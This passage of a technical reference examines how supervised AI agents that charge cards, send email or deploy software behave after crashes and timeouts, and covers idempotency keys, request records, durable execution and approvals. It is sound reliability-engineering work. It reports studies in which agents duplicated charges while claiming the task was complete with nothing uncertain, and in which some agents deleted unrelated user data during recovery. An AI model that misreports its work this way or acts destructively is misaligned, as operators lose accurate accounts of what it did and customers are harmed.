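To find the share of failures that restarts repair, researchers could sort the failed runs by whether a process crashed, a limit ended it, or it exited normally, then restart the crashed agents and count how many complete the task correctly. If, for example, 20 of 100 failed runs ended in a crash and a restart fixed half of those, supervision would repair 10% of the failures. Better restart rules could raise this to 20% at most, because the other 80 runs would never reach the supervisor as crashes. Any system that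 restarts agents only after a crash can repair at most the share of failures that end in one.

Gray makes a related distinction between *availability*, which means doing the right thing in time, and *reliability*, which means not doing the wrong thing. He calculates availability from the average time between failures and the average time to repair one:

```text
availability = time between failures / (time between failures + time to repair)
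```

An automatic restart shortens the repair time. If the charging subagent crashes after every hour of work and a replacement takes one second to start, the formula gives an availability of 99.97%. If an employee takes an hour to notice the crash and restart the subagent, availability falls to 50%. But the formula counts only detected failures. A subagent with a wrong invoice list could reach 99.97% and still charge every customer the wrong amount.

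## What a restart does when the agent has already acted

Suppose the charging subagent crashes while handling customer 14, and its supervisor restarts it immediately. (The accounts tree makes this subagent a temporary child to prevent such a restart.) The replacement gets the same list of customers but not its predecessor's conversation, and it skips every customer whom the task record lists as paid. Whether customer 14 pays once, twice or not at all depends on when the crash happens.

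### Four moments at which the subagent can crash

For each customer, the subagent sends a request, the payment service charges the card and replies, and the subagent writes the reply to the task record:

| Moment of the crash | Entry in the task record | If the replacement charges customer 14 | If the replacement skips customer 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the subagent sends the request | None | One charge | No charge |
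| While the request is in flight | None | Usually two charges | Usually one charge, but none if the request gets lost |
| After the charge, before the subagent records the reply | None | Two charges | One charge, but no receipt |
| After the subagent records the reply | Paid | Two charges | One charge |

A crash after the reply is recorded does no harm as long as the replacement reads the record. The replacement can't tell the other three cases apart, because none of them leaves an entry in the record. The crash also doesn't stop a request that has already left the company's machine, so the charge may still go through after the replacement has started. Always repeating unrecorded charges therefore risks charging customers twice, while never repeating them risks not charging them at all.

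Which risk is worse depends on what the two mistakes cost. Let *p* be the chance that the original request has gone through or still will, *D* the cost of a double charge and *M* the cost of a missed one:

```text
expected cost of repeating = p × D
expected cost of skipping  = (1 − p) × M
```

Repeating is cheaper only if *p* is less than *M* / (*M* + *D*). If a double charge costs the company $50 in refunds and complaints and a missed charge costs $10 in delay, the threshold is about 17%.

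Suppose the subagent spends 20 seconds on each customer, two of them on the payment request. A crash at a random moment has a 10% chance of falling within those two seconds, so repeating is cheaper on average than skipping ($5 against $9). But many crashes aren't random. If the subagent crashes because the payment service didn't answer in time, it has already sent the request. If 80% of such requests go through, repeating costs $40 on average and skipping costs $2. For the receipt subagent, repeating is cheaper even after a timeout if a duplicate receipt costs $1 in annoyance and a missing one costs $5. A restart type can't distinguish between these cases.

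The replacement could instead query the payment service to check whether customer 14 has paid. The result is reliable if the subagent crashed before sending the request or well after the charge. If the request is still in flight, however, the service may show no payment shortly before the charge goes through, and an immediate restart makes this more likely.

*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) lists three reasons a lookup can find nothing: the request failed for good, it is still running, or it succeeded but the lookup is out of date. An unprotected retry duplicates the action in the last two cases. The paper counts a retry as justified only if there is proof that the original request ended without effect and can't take effect later, or if the service guarantees that a repeat is harmless. By this standard, a blind retry is a mistake even if it turns out well.

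Services usually give that guarantee through an *idempotency key*, a label sent with a request so that the service carries out at most one request with that label.

### LIMBO: six services and twelve kinds of fault

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how often agents duplicate an action when something goes wrong with a request. The study uses LIMBO, a simulated workplace with six services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. Agents carry out tasks such as billing two or three customers for an invoice and then notifying the finance department. LIMBO interferes with one request per episode in one of twelve ways:

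| What the agent sees | What has really happened | Kinds of fault |
|---|---|---|
| A timeout | Nothing; or the service acted and the reply got lost; or it acts 90 seconds later; or it acts between 40 seconds and two hours later | 4 |
| A server error | Nothing; or the service acted | 2 |
| A timeout on a batch of items | The service processed the first half | 1 |
| Success | The network delivered the request twice, and the service acted twice | 1 |
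| A clear refusal, such as a rate limit or an outage | Nothing | 4 |

LIMBO counts the actions in the services' own ledger, so an agent's account of its work does not affect its score. A refunded double charge still counts as a duplicate. The study covers 25,930 episodes with nine models from five providers. Most ran in minimal scaffolding, and some ran in three production harnesses (GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and OpenAI's Codex CLI).

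### Why checking is not always enough

Li proves two propositions about what an agent can achieve after a timeout. One concerns a service that does not accept idempotency keys. Suppose an agent decides what to do only from what it can observe, and always completes the task within some time *T* if the original request never takes effect. Then there are delays for which it is certain to duplicate the action. For the charging subagent, with *T* at ten minutes, the proof goes like this:

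1. Imagine a world in which the payment service never carries out the original request. The only way to complete the task is to send the request again, so the subagent does so within ten minutes.
2. Now imagine a world in which the service carries out the original request after an hour. For that first hour, every lookup gives the same answer as in the other world.
3. The subagent has the same information in both worlds, so it acts the same way and sends the second request within ten minutes here too.
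4. After an hour, the original request takes effect as well, and the customer has paid twice.

The general proof holds only if the delay is longer than *T* plus the time a completed action takes to show up in lookups. The subagent still has two options. It can refuse to finish the task and pass it to a person, or it can wait if it knows the longest possible delay. If the payment service guarantees that no request takes more than two minutes to take effect, the subagent can wait two minutes plus any lookup lag and then trust the answer, but few services publish such a limit.

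With idempotency keys, the problem goes away. Li's other proposition assumes a service that carries out each key at most once, returns the original result to repeats, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. An agent that resends the request with the same key until it gets a reply then causes exactly one action:

1. Every copy of the request has the same key, including one that is still in flight, so the service acts at most once.
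2. The agent keeps resending until the service confirms the action, so the service acts at least once.

Both steps assume that the agent keeps running. After a crash, the replacement may not have the old key, and a request with a new key can charge the customer twice. If the subagent is temporary and no other process asks for a replacement, no process resends the request, and the customer may never pay.

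### What the agents did

The six strongest models, which Li calls frontier models, did very well when a lookup could settle the matter and badly when it could not:

| Fault | Episodes with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| The service acted, but the reply got lost | 0.5% |
| The service acted, but reported a server error | 8% |
| The request was still in flight | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% |

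After a lost reply, the strong models nearly always checked before they tried again, while two weaker models duplicated the action in 18% of cases. When the request was still in flight, checking did not help because it found nothing. Of the agents that sent the request again within a minute, 69% caused a duplicate, as did all 123 that waited at least a minute. Almost all of those 123 had waited for the lookup to catch up, but they timed the wait from the error, when the original request had not yet taken effect.

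Keys made a much larger difference than anything the models did. In the basic version of LIMBO, only billing and one social network accept them. When Li made every action that is unsafe to repeat accept keys, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The agents attached keys in 98% of episodes. Duplicates fell from 61% to 9% for requests in flight and from 74% to 7% for double deliveries. (These figures pool four models, one of them weak.) None of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or made up a new one for the retry.

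Waiting before checking is a good substitute for keys only when delays are short and known. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, software that waited two minutes before checking got 99% of episodes exactly right. When the delay could be anything up to two hours, software that waited an hour got 84% right, and the average episode took 50 simulated minutes. Software that attached keys automatically got 94% right in a minute and a half.

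A lookup can even lead to more duplicates. Actions an agent could check had more duplicates (about 30%) than actions on services without a lookup (13%), where the strong models usually asked a human operator instead. LIMBO's operator always knows whether an action went through, but the company's bookkeeper, like the agent, can't see a charge that is still in flight. The agents also showed no sign of taking more care with actions they couldn't reverse, such as sending an email.

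In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task. In 80% of them, it also listed no action as uncertain. A supervisor above such an agent would receive a normal exit signal, and the bookkeeper would get a report with no sign that a customer had paid twice.

The choice of harness hardly affected duplicate rates. With the same models, the rates were 26% in the minimal scaffolding and between 27% and 30% in the three production harnesses. LIMBO's services are simulated, its tasks are fairly short, and the rates depend on the mix of faults Li chose. The differences between kinds of fault are more informative than the overall averages because they match the predictions of the two propositions.

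### Related studies of repeated actions

Li also summarises *Did It Happen?*, a 2026 study in which Sun gave five models identical timeouts in pairs of situations, where the action had happened in one and not in the other. Without a status lookup or a stable key, the models retried blindly about half the time, compared with 0.5% in LIMBO. Some of the gap probably comes from the choice of models, and some from the wording of the task. LIMBO's instructions end with a request that every action happen exactly once. When Li removed that request, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on faults that a lookup can resolve, mostly among the weaker models.

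Swamy's IdempotencyBench uses scripted agents instead of live models and concludes that the software underneath the agent has to prevent duplicates because prompting cannot. LIMBO supports this for requests in flight and double deliveries, but when replies were lost, a strong model with careful instructions did nearly as well as any software could.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) puts the check in ordinary code. After an unclear error, a wrapper around the tool checks whether the action has happened and retries only if it has not. In the setting with the most faults, this reduced the share of runs with duplicates from 72% to 20% on a task that included a welcome message, and from 76% to 20% on an invoice task. A version that checked but never retried did slightly better than the full wrapper, with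 duplicates in 20% of runs against 28%. The sample is small (one model, two tasks, 25 runs per setting), but the result is plausible because each retry is another chance to repeat an action.

Li tested a similar wrapper and found little benefit for strong models, which already check for themselves. A more elaborate version backfired with GPT-6 Sol. Told that the wrapper would check before any identical retry, the model asked the human operator less often, and its duplicate rate for requests still in flight rose from 50% to 71%.

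The timing of the failure matters just as much in Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*. They ran each task twice, with and without a fault, and counted recoveries only among tasks that the agent could complete without one. On four tasks that consist of several steps, two commercial models recovered at these rates:

| Response to the fault | Fault before the change | Fault partway through | Reply lost after the change |
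|---|---|---|---|
| Retry immediately | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Retry with a key, where the service accepts one | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check, then retry | 77% | 26% | 75% |

If an agent fails before it makes the change, an immediate retry is as good as any other option. In runs where the agent was capable of the task, these retries caused no duplicates on any of the twelve test tasks.

The middle column matters for agents that deploy software, because a deployment can stop halfway. In the cloud task, the check found that the new version was already running, so the agent only had to switch traffic to it. In a Git task, the interrupted step left behind a lock file that blocked the retry. A replacement agent needs to know about such a state and also have the permission and tools to repair it.

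When Sah and colleagues added working keys to all twelve test services, recovery after a lost reply rose from 33% to 97%. Their classification of faults also includes a crash after the reply arrives but before the agent saves it, which they could not test with their software. Such a crash can make a subagent that handles charges lose track of a confirmed payment.

### A replacement that does not remember the call

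LIMBO's results do not transfer directly to supervised agents, because its agents were still running after the fault. They had the failed call and the timeout in their conversations, which led the strong models to check. After a clean restart, the replacement agent has no error to react to. Unless the scaffolding gives it a record of the attempt, customer 14 looks like any other customer who has not paid.

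Two of LIMBO's tests come closer to this situation. In one, the network delivered a request twice. The agent also saw no error, and even the strongest models had a 74% duplicate rate. In the other, software below the model repeated failed requests without telling it, and the share of episodes in which everything happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. A supervisor that restarts a subagent that makes charges also repeats work automatically, and it has even less information about the request.

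The comparison is not exact, because a replacement can look up the customer before it charges the card, which is impossible when the network has already delivered the request twice. But the 0.5% figure for lost replies seems too optimistic for a clean restart, because it depends on a warning that the replacement never gets.

### Experiments that kill the agent

In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) killed the software that runs the agent, sometimes before an external action and sometimes after it, and then replayed the interrupted requests. The actions were adding an alert, creating or updating a ticket, and moving a case from one state to another. In three simple set-ups, 117 of 200 replays repeated the action. None did in the full set-up, which records each action before sending it, uses keys that the service honours, and checks with the service after a crash.

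Xu also removed parts of the full set-up to see what each contributes:

- Without the record of actions, no action happened twice, but 170 of 170 completed actions were missing from the software's own books. It recovered in 200 of 300 cases instead of all 300.
- Without the check after a crash, no action happened twice either, but in all 100 cases where the crash came after the action, the software could not tell whether it had happened.

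A key can therefore prevent a second charge to customer 14 while the company still can't tell whether the customer has paid. The receipt subagent would then have no basis for deciding whether to write a receipt.

Xu found in a further experiment that the state change was safe even in the simple set-ups when a reply got lost. The service accepts the change only if the case is in the expected earlier state, so it rejected the repeated request. A payment service could offer similar protection by accepting a charge only while the invoice is marked as unpaid.

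The full set-up handled only about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. This slowdown matters little for an agent, because the median delay grew by about 91 milliseconds on the slower of the two test machines, while a model call takes seconds. A more serious drawback is that the software does not mark an action as complete without saved evidence. When Xu made evidence saves fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved.

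Xu collected the models' answers beforehand, so each replay repeated the same request word for word. A live model may word the request differently. According to *ACRFence* (2026), an agent restored from a saved state can create a new identifier for the same request, and the service then treats it as a new request. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) cites a crash experiment called Rubicon, in which agents created new identifiers in 29 of 66 recoveries.

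Even when a model has the correct key, it may not choose it. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and an invalid one. It used the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt labeled the invalid key an "alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt labeled it a "candidate recovery key". Two larger models chose correctly every time. A replacement agent that reads old logs could easily find several confusingly labeled keys, so it's safer for ordinary code to supply the right one.

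A crash after the reply has been recorded should be harmless, but some frameworks mishandle it. Khan (2026) tested five frameworks in *Resume Means Resume*, without using a language model. LangGraph, LangChain's framework for long-running agents, repeated recorded work after a forced kill but not after a planned pause. CrewAI repeated completed steps, contrary to its documentation. None of the 12 agent frameworks surveyed in *ACRFence* ensures that each tool call takes effect exactly once.

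Khan also had several processes resume the same paused LangGraph run at once. In most tests, every process carried out the action that was waiting for approval. In the same way, if a broken network connection leads two machines to each start a replacement for the same charging subagent, one human approval could result in two payments.

Restarting an agent mid-task works well when repeating its work is harmless. In *LogAct* (2026), a subagent was computing checksums for 2,000 folders when the experimenters killed it after 1,184. A recovery agent spent 31 seconds reading the log of its predecessor's intended actions, found a faster method, and finished the remaining folders in under a second. Repeating a checksum uses only a little processor time, so this case is more like restarting the invoice subagent than the charging subagent.

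### Harm other than repetition

Most of these experiments count duplicates, but an agent can recover badly in other ways. Trofimov and Novikov studied recorded runs in which an agent's own code failed after changing something, such as adding an item to a shopping cart. In 71% of 1,897 such failures, the agent rewrote the code and made the same changes again.

They then examined a sample of 200 failures. In 143 of them, they could confirm that the failed code had changed something and could judge the outcome. The recovery did harm in 30 of those, and they estimate the overall rate at about 25%. Twenty of the 30 were duplicates. In four, the agent deleted data unrelated to the task, for example by emptying a cart that the user had filled before the run. In the other six, it did something new and wrong, such as ordering the wrong product. The agents almost never repaired the damage.

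These agents also kept their conversations, and most of the models were old or small, so the rate may differ for a restarted agent with a current model. But a key doesn't prevent a mistake the agent makes for the first time. For example, a replacement charging subagent might find a half-finished invoice and cancel it to start clean, and the payment service would accept the cancellation as a new and valid request.

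### Healthy siblings stopped in mid-action

A crash under `one_for_one` creates at most one uncertain charge. The wider restart strategies can create more, because they also stop siblings that were working normally. If a supervisor has *n* children, each child spends a fraction *f* of its time with a request in flight, and *s* is the chance that the shutdown interrupts such a request, then a crash under `one_for_all` creates this many additional uncertain outcomes on average:

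```text
(n − 1) × f × s
```

Under `rest_for_one`, the average is half as large if every child is equally likely to crash, because on average half of the crashed child's siblings started after it.

Suppose the company runs twenty charging subagents under one supervisor. Each again spends two of every 20 seconds on a payment request, so *f* is 10%. If the payment service slows down and each request takes 30 seconds instead of two, the subagent spends 30 of every 48 seconds waiting, and *f* rises to 62.5%:

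| Situation | `one_for_one` | `rest_for_one` | `one_for_all` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal service, siblings stop at once | 0 | 0.95 | 1.9 |
| Normal service, siblings get five seconds to finish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow service, siblings stop at once | 0 | 5.9 | 11.9 |
| Slow service, siblings get five seconds to finish | 0 | 4.9 | 9.9 |

By default, OTP gives a subagent five seconds to shut down. That is rarely enough when the service is slow, though it is enough when the service is fast, provided the subagents trap exits and can react while a request is in flight. A slow service also makes subagents time out and crash, so the crash comes when the most requests are in flight. One timeout under `one_for_all` could leave the company with about a dozen charges to investigate, including the one that timed out.

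`one_for_one` does not fully prevent this, because a supervisor that exceeds its restart limit stops every child. If a payment service slows down, several subagents are likely to time out at about the same moment, and restarting them could exceed that limit.

The accounts tree runs the same risk whenever its orchestrator crashes, so the charging subagent's 30-second waiting time matters then too.

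`one_for_all` makes a group's internal state consistent but can leave the outside world less consistent. It suits agents that only read and calculate, because stopping them does no harm beyond repeated model calls. Agents that charge cards, send email or deploy software should have a separate `one_for_one` supervisor, so that a crash in an agent that reads invoices doesn't interrupt a payment.

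## What must be recorded for an agent to be restarted safely

When a supervisor restarts a process, the new process has only its start-up arguments and whatever it can read from elsewhere. Armstrong therefore lists *stable storage*, meaning storage that survives a crash, among six requirements for a fault-tolerant system. Erlang's libraries provide it, for example through the Mnesia database, but the language itself does not. Armstrong also cites Schneider, who wanted a computer to stop when it fails, notify the others, and keep part of its storage through the crash. Erlang processes provide the first property by crashing, and links provide the second, but the programmer has to provide the third.

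If an agent acts on the outside world, stable storage must hold the requests the agent has sent and the permissions and instructions people gave it during the job.

### Write, send, write again

Ordinary code around the payment tool can handle every charge in the same way:

1. It writes the complete request to the task record, together with an idempotency key and the time.
2. It waits until the entry is on disk.
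3. It sends the request with the key.
4. It writes the payment service's reply into the same entry.
5. It passes the reply to the model.

Between steps 3 and 4, the entry for customer 14 might look like this:

```text
key         charge:invoice-2026-03-014
request     customer 14, 120.00 USD, "Invoice 2026-03-014"
first sent  3 April, 10:41
reply       none yet
```

After a restart, the code reads the record before the model does anything:

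- If there is no entry, no request has left the company, and the subagent can charge the customer normally.
- If the entry has a reply, the code uses that reply and sends nothing.
- If the entry has no reply, the code sends the stored request again under the stored key.

In the last case, the code does not need to determine when the crash happened, because the service acts on each key at most once.

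The order of acting and recording matters because no transaction can cover both a company's own disk and somebody else's service, as course slides from the University of Texas at Austin point out. As with Jido's saved state, acting first can leave a charge with no entry, while recording first can leave an entry with no charge. The second error is harmless if the code can safely resend the request. Databases also record first, a method called write-ahead logging. The action and its record are still separate operations, and *L3M* (2026), a design for agent software built around a log, acknowledges that a crash between them can leave a call that still needs to be resolved.

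In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a log entry counts as written once the operating system has it, even if it is not yet on disk. Such an entry survives a crash of the agent but perhaps not a power cut. For payments, it seems worth waiting until the entry is on disk, since the delay is short compared with a model call.

Two processes that write to the same log can also damage it or both act on the same entry. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* describes two remedies. A lock file is simple, but a crashed process leaves its lock behind, and two successors may both try to take it over. A *lease* is a claim that expires, so it leaves no stale lock, but it requires a check at every write.

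### A key for each intended action

The key has to identify the action that the company wants, whichever process carries it out and however often it tries:

| Key made from | After a restart | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A random value for each attempt | Changes | Every retry counts as a new charge |
| The agent, the request's contents and the time period | Changes if any of these does | A replacement that words the request differently charges again |
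| The workflow run and the step | Stays the same within the run | Changes if somebody starts the job over as a new run |
| The customer | Stays the same | A second invoice for the same customer looks like a repeat |
| The invoice and the action | Stays the same | Needs unique invoice numbers |

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues use the second kind of key, which works while one agent is running but is fragile across restarts. The third kind comes from Temporal, a system described below. Continuum's *Idempotency*, a guide to an Elixir library, uses an order number so that the key stays the same in a new run. That is better for the accounts, because a bookkeeper who starts the March accounts over should not charge everybody again.

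A step number in the orchestrator's plan would be a poor basis for a key, because a restarted model may divide the job differently. The model should not make up the key either. In LIMBO, the simulated workplace that tests how agents handle failed requests, adding "-retry1" to a key was one way to defeat it. Li recommends that the software set one key for each intended action and replace any other key the model supplies. For the accounts, ordinary code can create the key when an invoice enters the task record, before any charging subagent exists.

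A key that is too general causes the opposite error. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design that computes keys from selected fields of a request and, for 24 hours by default, returns the first result for any request with the same key. If the fields were the customer and the amount, two $120 invoices for the same customer on the same day would lead to one charge and two reports of success.

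Some interfaces let an agent leave the key out. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) examines a checkout protocol that requires a key in its ordinary web interface but makes it optional in its version for MCP, a standard way of connecting agents to tools. In the paper's formal model, repeating a request without a key can repeat both the payment and the order.

### Why the model should not write the request again

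Suppose the first charging subagent described a charge as "Invoice for March" and its replacement writes "March invoice". The payment company Stripe compares a repeated request with the original and returns an error if they differ, "to prevent accidental misuse". This prevents a second charge, but the replacement can't tell from its conversation why the error occurred. If it responds by creating a new key, the customer pays twice. The code should therefore resend the stored request word for word, without asking a model to compose it again.

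A changed request needs a new key only when the company wants a new action, such as charging another card the customer supplied after the first was declined. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* says to first confirm that the original request failed and is not still running.

Resending under the same key also has limits. If Stripe's server fails partway through a charge, it may store the error as the reply to that key. Every repeat then gets the same error, even if the charge went through, so code that resends until it sees a success would never stop. Li's proof that resending works assumes that the service eventually confirms the original result. With a stored error, the code has to look up the charge or wait for a notification from Stripe. Stripe recommends attaching the company's own identifier to each request so that the company can later match its records with Stripe's.

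Keys also expire. Stripe keeps them for at least 24 hours, or 30 days in a newer version of its interface, while Chargebee's *Idempotent requests* gives a window of only 30 minutes for that billing service. *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026) looks for payment software whose retries can outlast the key:

```text
longest time from first attempt to last retry < lifetime of the key
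```

Symphony doubles the delay between attempts from ten seconds up to five minutes, which breaks this rule at Chargebee. Even if every attempt fails instantly, the retry after the tenth wait comes 1,810 seconds after the first attempt, ten seconds too late. At Stripe, a subagent that crashes at six on Friday evening and restarts at nine on Monday morning is 39 hours past the older interface's 24-hour limit. Stripe then advises against retrying, with either the old key or a new one, until somebody has found out what happened. This is why the entry includes the time of the first attempt.

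### Services that accept no key

Few of LIMBO's services accept keys, and Li suspects that many real services do worse. A replacement agent can still check whether an action happened if the request left a recognisable mark.

The slides from UT Austin use the example of a pull request. The code puts a marker in its text that names the task and the exact version of the program. After a crash, it searches for the marker:

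- If it finds none, it creates the pull request.
- If it finds one with the right contents, it records that pull request as its own.
- If it finds one with different contents, it stops and alerts a person.

Searching by title would be unsafe because somebody else's draft may have the same title. The slides also treat the service as more reliable than the company's own record, which may list a pull request that somebody has since closed. The code should therefore check the service before it acts.

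According to the slides, this procedure ends with one pull request no matter where the last attempt died, but it may not if the original request is still in flight or the search results are out of date. The code should first wait for the longest delay that the service allows, and ask a person if the service does not specify one.

### Engines that replay recorded steps

Temporal and Restate are *durable execution* engines, which do this kind of recording as a program runs. The programmer separates the code that decides what to do next from the steps that interact with the outside world, and the engine saves the result of each completed step. After a crash, the engine reruns the deciding code from the beginning, but supplies the saved result of each completed step instead of repeating the step. The program soon reaches the point where it stopped, with its variables restored, whereas an OTP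 supervisor would restart it in its initial state.

The code that decides what an agent does next must make the same choices every time it is rerun, so anything that can vary has to be a recorded step. Temporal includes language model calls among the steps whose results are worth saving. A restarted agent can then recover its conversation, including the exact text of any request the model had already written, without paying for the same calls again.

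*LogAct* objects that durable execution assumes a fixed sequence of steps, while an agent's model chooses each step as it goes. This objection seems too strong, because the loop around the model is fixed code and repeats the same steps when given the model's saved answers.

The engines promise less for outside calls than for their own state:

| Engine | If a crash interrupts a step | What the documentation recommends |
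|---|---|---|
| Temporal | Runs it again, even if the outside call had just succeeded | Steps that are safe to repeat, and keys |
| Restate | Starts a new attempt, while the old one may still be running and send its request | Cancelling the old attempt, and keys |
| AWS, default setting | Runs it again | Only for steps that are safe to repeat |
| AWS, at most once and without retries | Reports an error and does not repeat it | For actions such as charging a card |

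Temporal's *Activity Definition* guarantees that a step with retries will be "observed as completed exactly once", but the step may run several times before that. In the page's example, a program charges a customer and crashes just before it reports back, so the retry charges the customer again. A Temporal tutorial is therefore wrong to claim that no step runs to completion more than once. Restate warns that even cancelling the old attempt cannot take back a request that has already reached another system.

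AWS's *Idempotency and retries* makes a similar mistake when it says that the at-most-once setting without retries guarantees that a step runs "exactly once". If the crash comes after the engine records the start of the step but before the request is sent, the step never charges the customer.

Temporal repeats an interrupted step from the beginning. If one step charges forty customers and crashes on the last, the retry starts again with the first customer, so each charge should be its own step.

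*Agent libOS* (2026) proposes a runtime for agents with a more cautious approach: it does not repeat an action with an unknown outcome until a check has produced enough evidence. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, the harness either marks such a call for the model as "outcome unknown, check before repeating" or pauses the conversation until a person resolves the matter. After a crash, it marks even calls that never started, which leads to an unnecessary check but not a second payment.

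### Returning to an earlier point

Replay restores the whole conversation, including any mistake that caused the failure, while a clean restart discards the finished work along with the mistake. As a compromise, the software in *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the conversation and the files in the agent's workspace each time the model makes a decision. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it chooses an earlier point and writes a note about what went wrong. The software restores the conversation and files from that point and adds the note.

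On MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering tasks with 5 to 12 checks each, GPT-5.4 agents that carried on after a failed check completed 62.2% of the tasks, and agents that could go back completed 87.8%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the figures were 78.7% and 83.1%. Agents that started over with notes from earlier attempts did worse there than those that carried on, completing 70.8%. In one MettleBench task, an agent started over 26 times and never succeeded, because each restart threw away correct repairs.

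Zhuang and colleagues also copied 50 failed runs at the point where they ended and continued each one both ways. Carrying on rescued 8% of the runs, and going back rescued 30%. This comparison is fairer than most because both continuations started from the same failure. However, they did not limit model usage, so some of the advantage of going back may come from extra usage. The agents were also stuck rather than crashed, and an automatic checker alerted them to this.

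A version that restored the conversation but not the files completed only 43.9% of the tasks, fewer than agents that never rolled back to an earlier state. A conversation that no longer matches the files seems to be worse than one full of errors. This is the most useful result for agents that act on the outside world, because restoring the conversation does not undo an action such as a payment.

Zhuang and colleagues state that their method does not repeat outside actions, because everything before the chosen point comes from the log. This holds only for actions before that point. If the charging subagent charges customer 14 and then returns to a moment before the charge, the restored conversation does not contain the charge, and the subagent may charge the customer again unless the note mentions the first charge. The task record must therefore be outside the workspace, or the software would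 rewind the record too.

### Holding back what cannot be undone

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of doubtful actions by delaying some of them. The programmer groups related steps, such as booking a flight, a hotel and a car, then emailing a confirmation. Atomix makes the bookings immediately and, if the group later fails, cancels them through *compensating actions*, new actions that offset earlier ones. It holds the email back until every other step has succeeded and no earlier conflicting work can still arrive. In the accounts, a receipt would likewise wait until the charge was confirmed.

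In a test with simulated retail customers, the researchers made 30% of tool calls go wrong. Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks cleanly and most other methods completed between none and two. But restoring a checkpoint and repeating the interrupted work completed 16, so on this test the two were about equal. They differed in a test of 500 emails that should not have gone out, because the work before them had failed or become outdated:

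| Method | Emails wrongly sent |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and repeating | 200 |
| No protection | 500 |
| Atomix, with email in the wrong class of action | 300 |

Every method sent all 500 emails that should have gone out, so Atomix did not achieve its result by blocking everything. Two older methods also stopped every email that should not have gone out, but they needed more code for each tool. The last row shows how much Atomix's result depends on the programmer, who has to specify which actions are irreversible.

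An agent that uses Atomix still needs the request record. The prototype runs in a single process, and Mohammadi and colleagues do not claim that actions happen exactly once after a crash. Atomix also releases held actions one at a time, so a failure halfway through sending forty receipts leaves twenty customers without one. Each receipt therefore needs its own entry in the record.

### Approvals, limits and late instructions

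Suppose customer 14 disputes an invoice, and the bookkeeper tells the orchestrator not to send that customer a receipt. The orchestrator agrees, then crashes five minutes later. Its replacement has no record of the exchange. It reads in the task record that customer 14 has paid and has no receipt, so it has one sent.

The scaffolding should therefore save every instruction before the agent replies to it. The model may still not read a saved instruction, or may misjudge whether it applies, so the code that sends email should check for prohibitions itself.

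Spending limits have the same problem. If the charging subagent gets a $5,000 limit as a start-up argument, the limit resets with each new process, and the subagent could spend $20,000 over four starts. The limit must apply to the whole job, and charges with an unknown outcome must count against it. With $3,200 confirmed and $400 in doubt, $1,400 is left. The code can subtract each amount when it writes the request and add it back only if the service confirms that the charge failed. It must not subtract the amount again when it resends the request. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* found this error in a draft protocol, where a retry after a lost reply could count the same cost twice.

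*L3M* keeps changes to permissions and budgets in the same log as messages and tool calls. A replacement agent that reads the log therefore gets the current limits along with the history of the work.

### Permissions that expire

*Fluid Structure, Rigid Record* proposes giving each agent a lease for one task instead of lasting permissions. The lease lists what the agent may read, use and change, its budget, and when the lease ends. It closes when the task is finished, the time or budget runs out, somebody orders a stop, or the agent misses a *heartbeat*, a regular signal that it is still running. The agent can pass on permissions only by starting a helper with narrower ones. The log records every grant and withdrawal.

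Expiring leases help when a subagent that makes charges loses contact with the rest of the system but keeps running. If the system waits for the old lease to expire before it starts a replacement, the two subagents cannot both begin new charges. A request the old subagent has already sent can still succeed, so each charge also needs an idempotency key.

This works only if every action passes through code that checks the lease, as the proposal acknowledges. A subagent with its own copy of the payment password could keep making payments after its lease expired, so the password should stay with the code that sends the requests.

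### Whether a replacement inherits an approval

Under these rules, a replacement agent needs its own lease. It is less clear whether the agent also needs new approval for something a person already approved.

There are good reasons to let the restarted agent inherit the approval. The bookkeeper approved a charge of $120 to customer 14 and probably did not care which process would make it. Asking again after every crash would delay the work, and people who see the same question repeatedly tend to stop reading it.

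However, the approval depended on what the bookkeeper saw, and a replacement may propose a different amount or a differently worded email. The predecessor may also have already used the approval. According to *Safe to Resume?* (2026), when LangGraph resumes an agent from an earlier checkpoint, the agent reruns every later step, including tool calls. If the bookkeeper approved a payment before the checkpoint and the agent made it afterward, the restored approval could cover a second payment.

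Attaching the approval to the stored request and its key, instead of to the agent, meets both concerns. A replacement may then send that exact request, or resend it under the same key, until the approval expires or somebody withdraws it. Changing the contents or the key requires a new approval. A general approval, such as permission to charge any customer up to $500 this month, leaves more to the agent's judgment. It seems safer for a person to renew it after a crash, unless the cause was clearly harmless, such as an outage at the model provider.

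Unlike permissions, prohibitions should bind every replacement agent until a person lifts them. If a permission expires too early, someone has to grant it again, but the early expiry of "do not send" lets the email go out.

### Which restart suits which action

With a complete request record, some agents that would otherwise have to be temporary can restart automatically. For example, the charging subagent can be transient if its start-up code resends unfinished requests under their old keys before the model starts. An agent that performs several kinds of action must be treated as cautiously as any of them requires, which is a reason to give each kind its own agent. If duplicates do little harm, as with receipts, a company may reasonably repeat the action without asking.

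The following table is this reference's own synthesis, not an established standard:

| Kind of action | Example | Restart type | What the code does after a crash | When to ask a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Reading invoices | Transient | Starts the work again | When the attempts run out |
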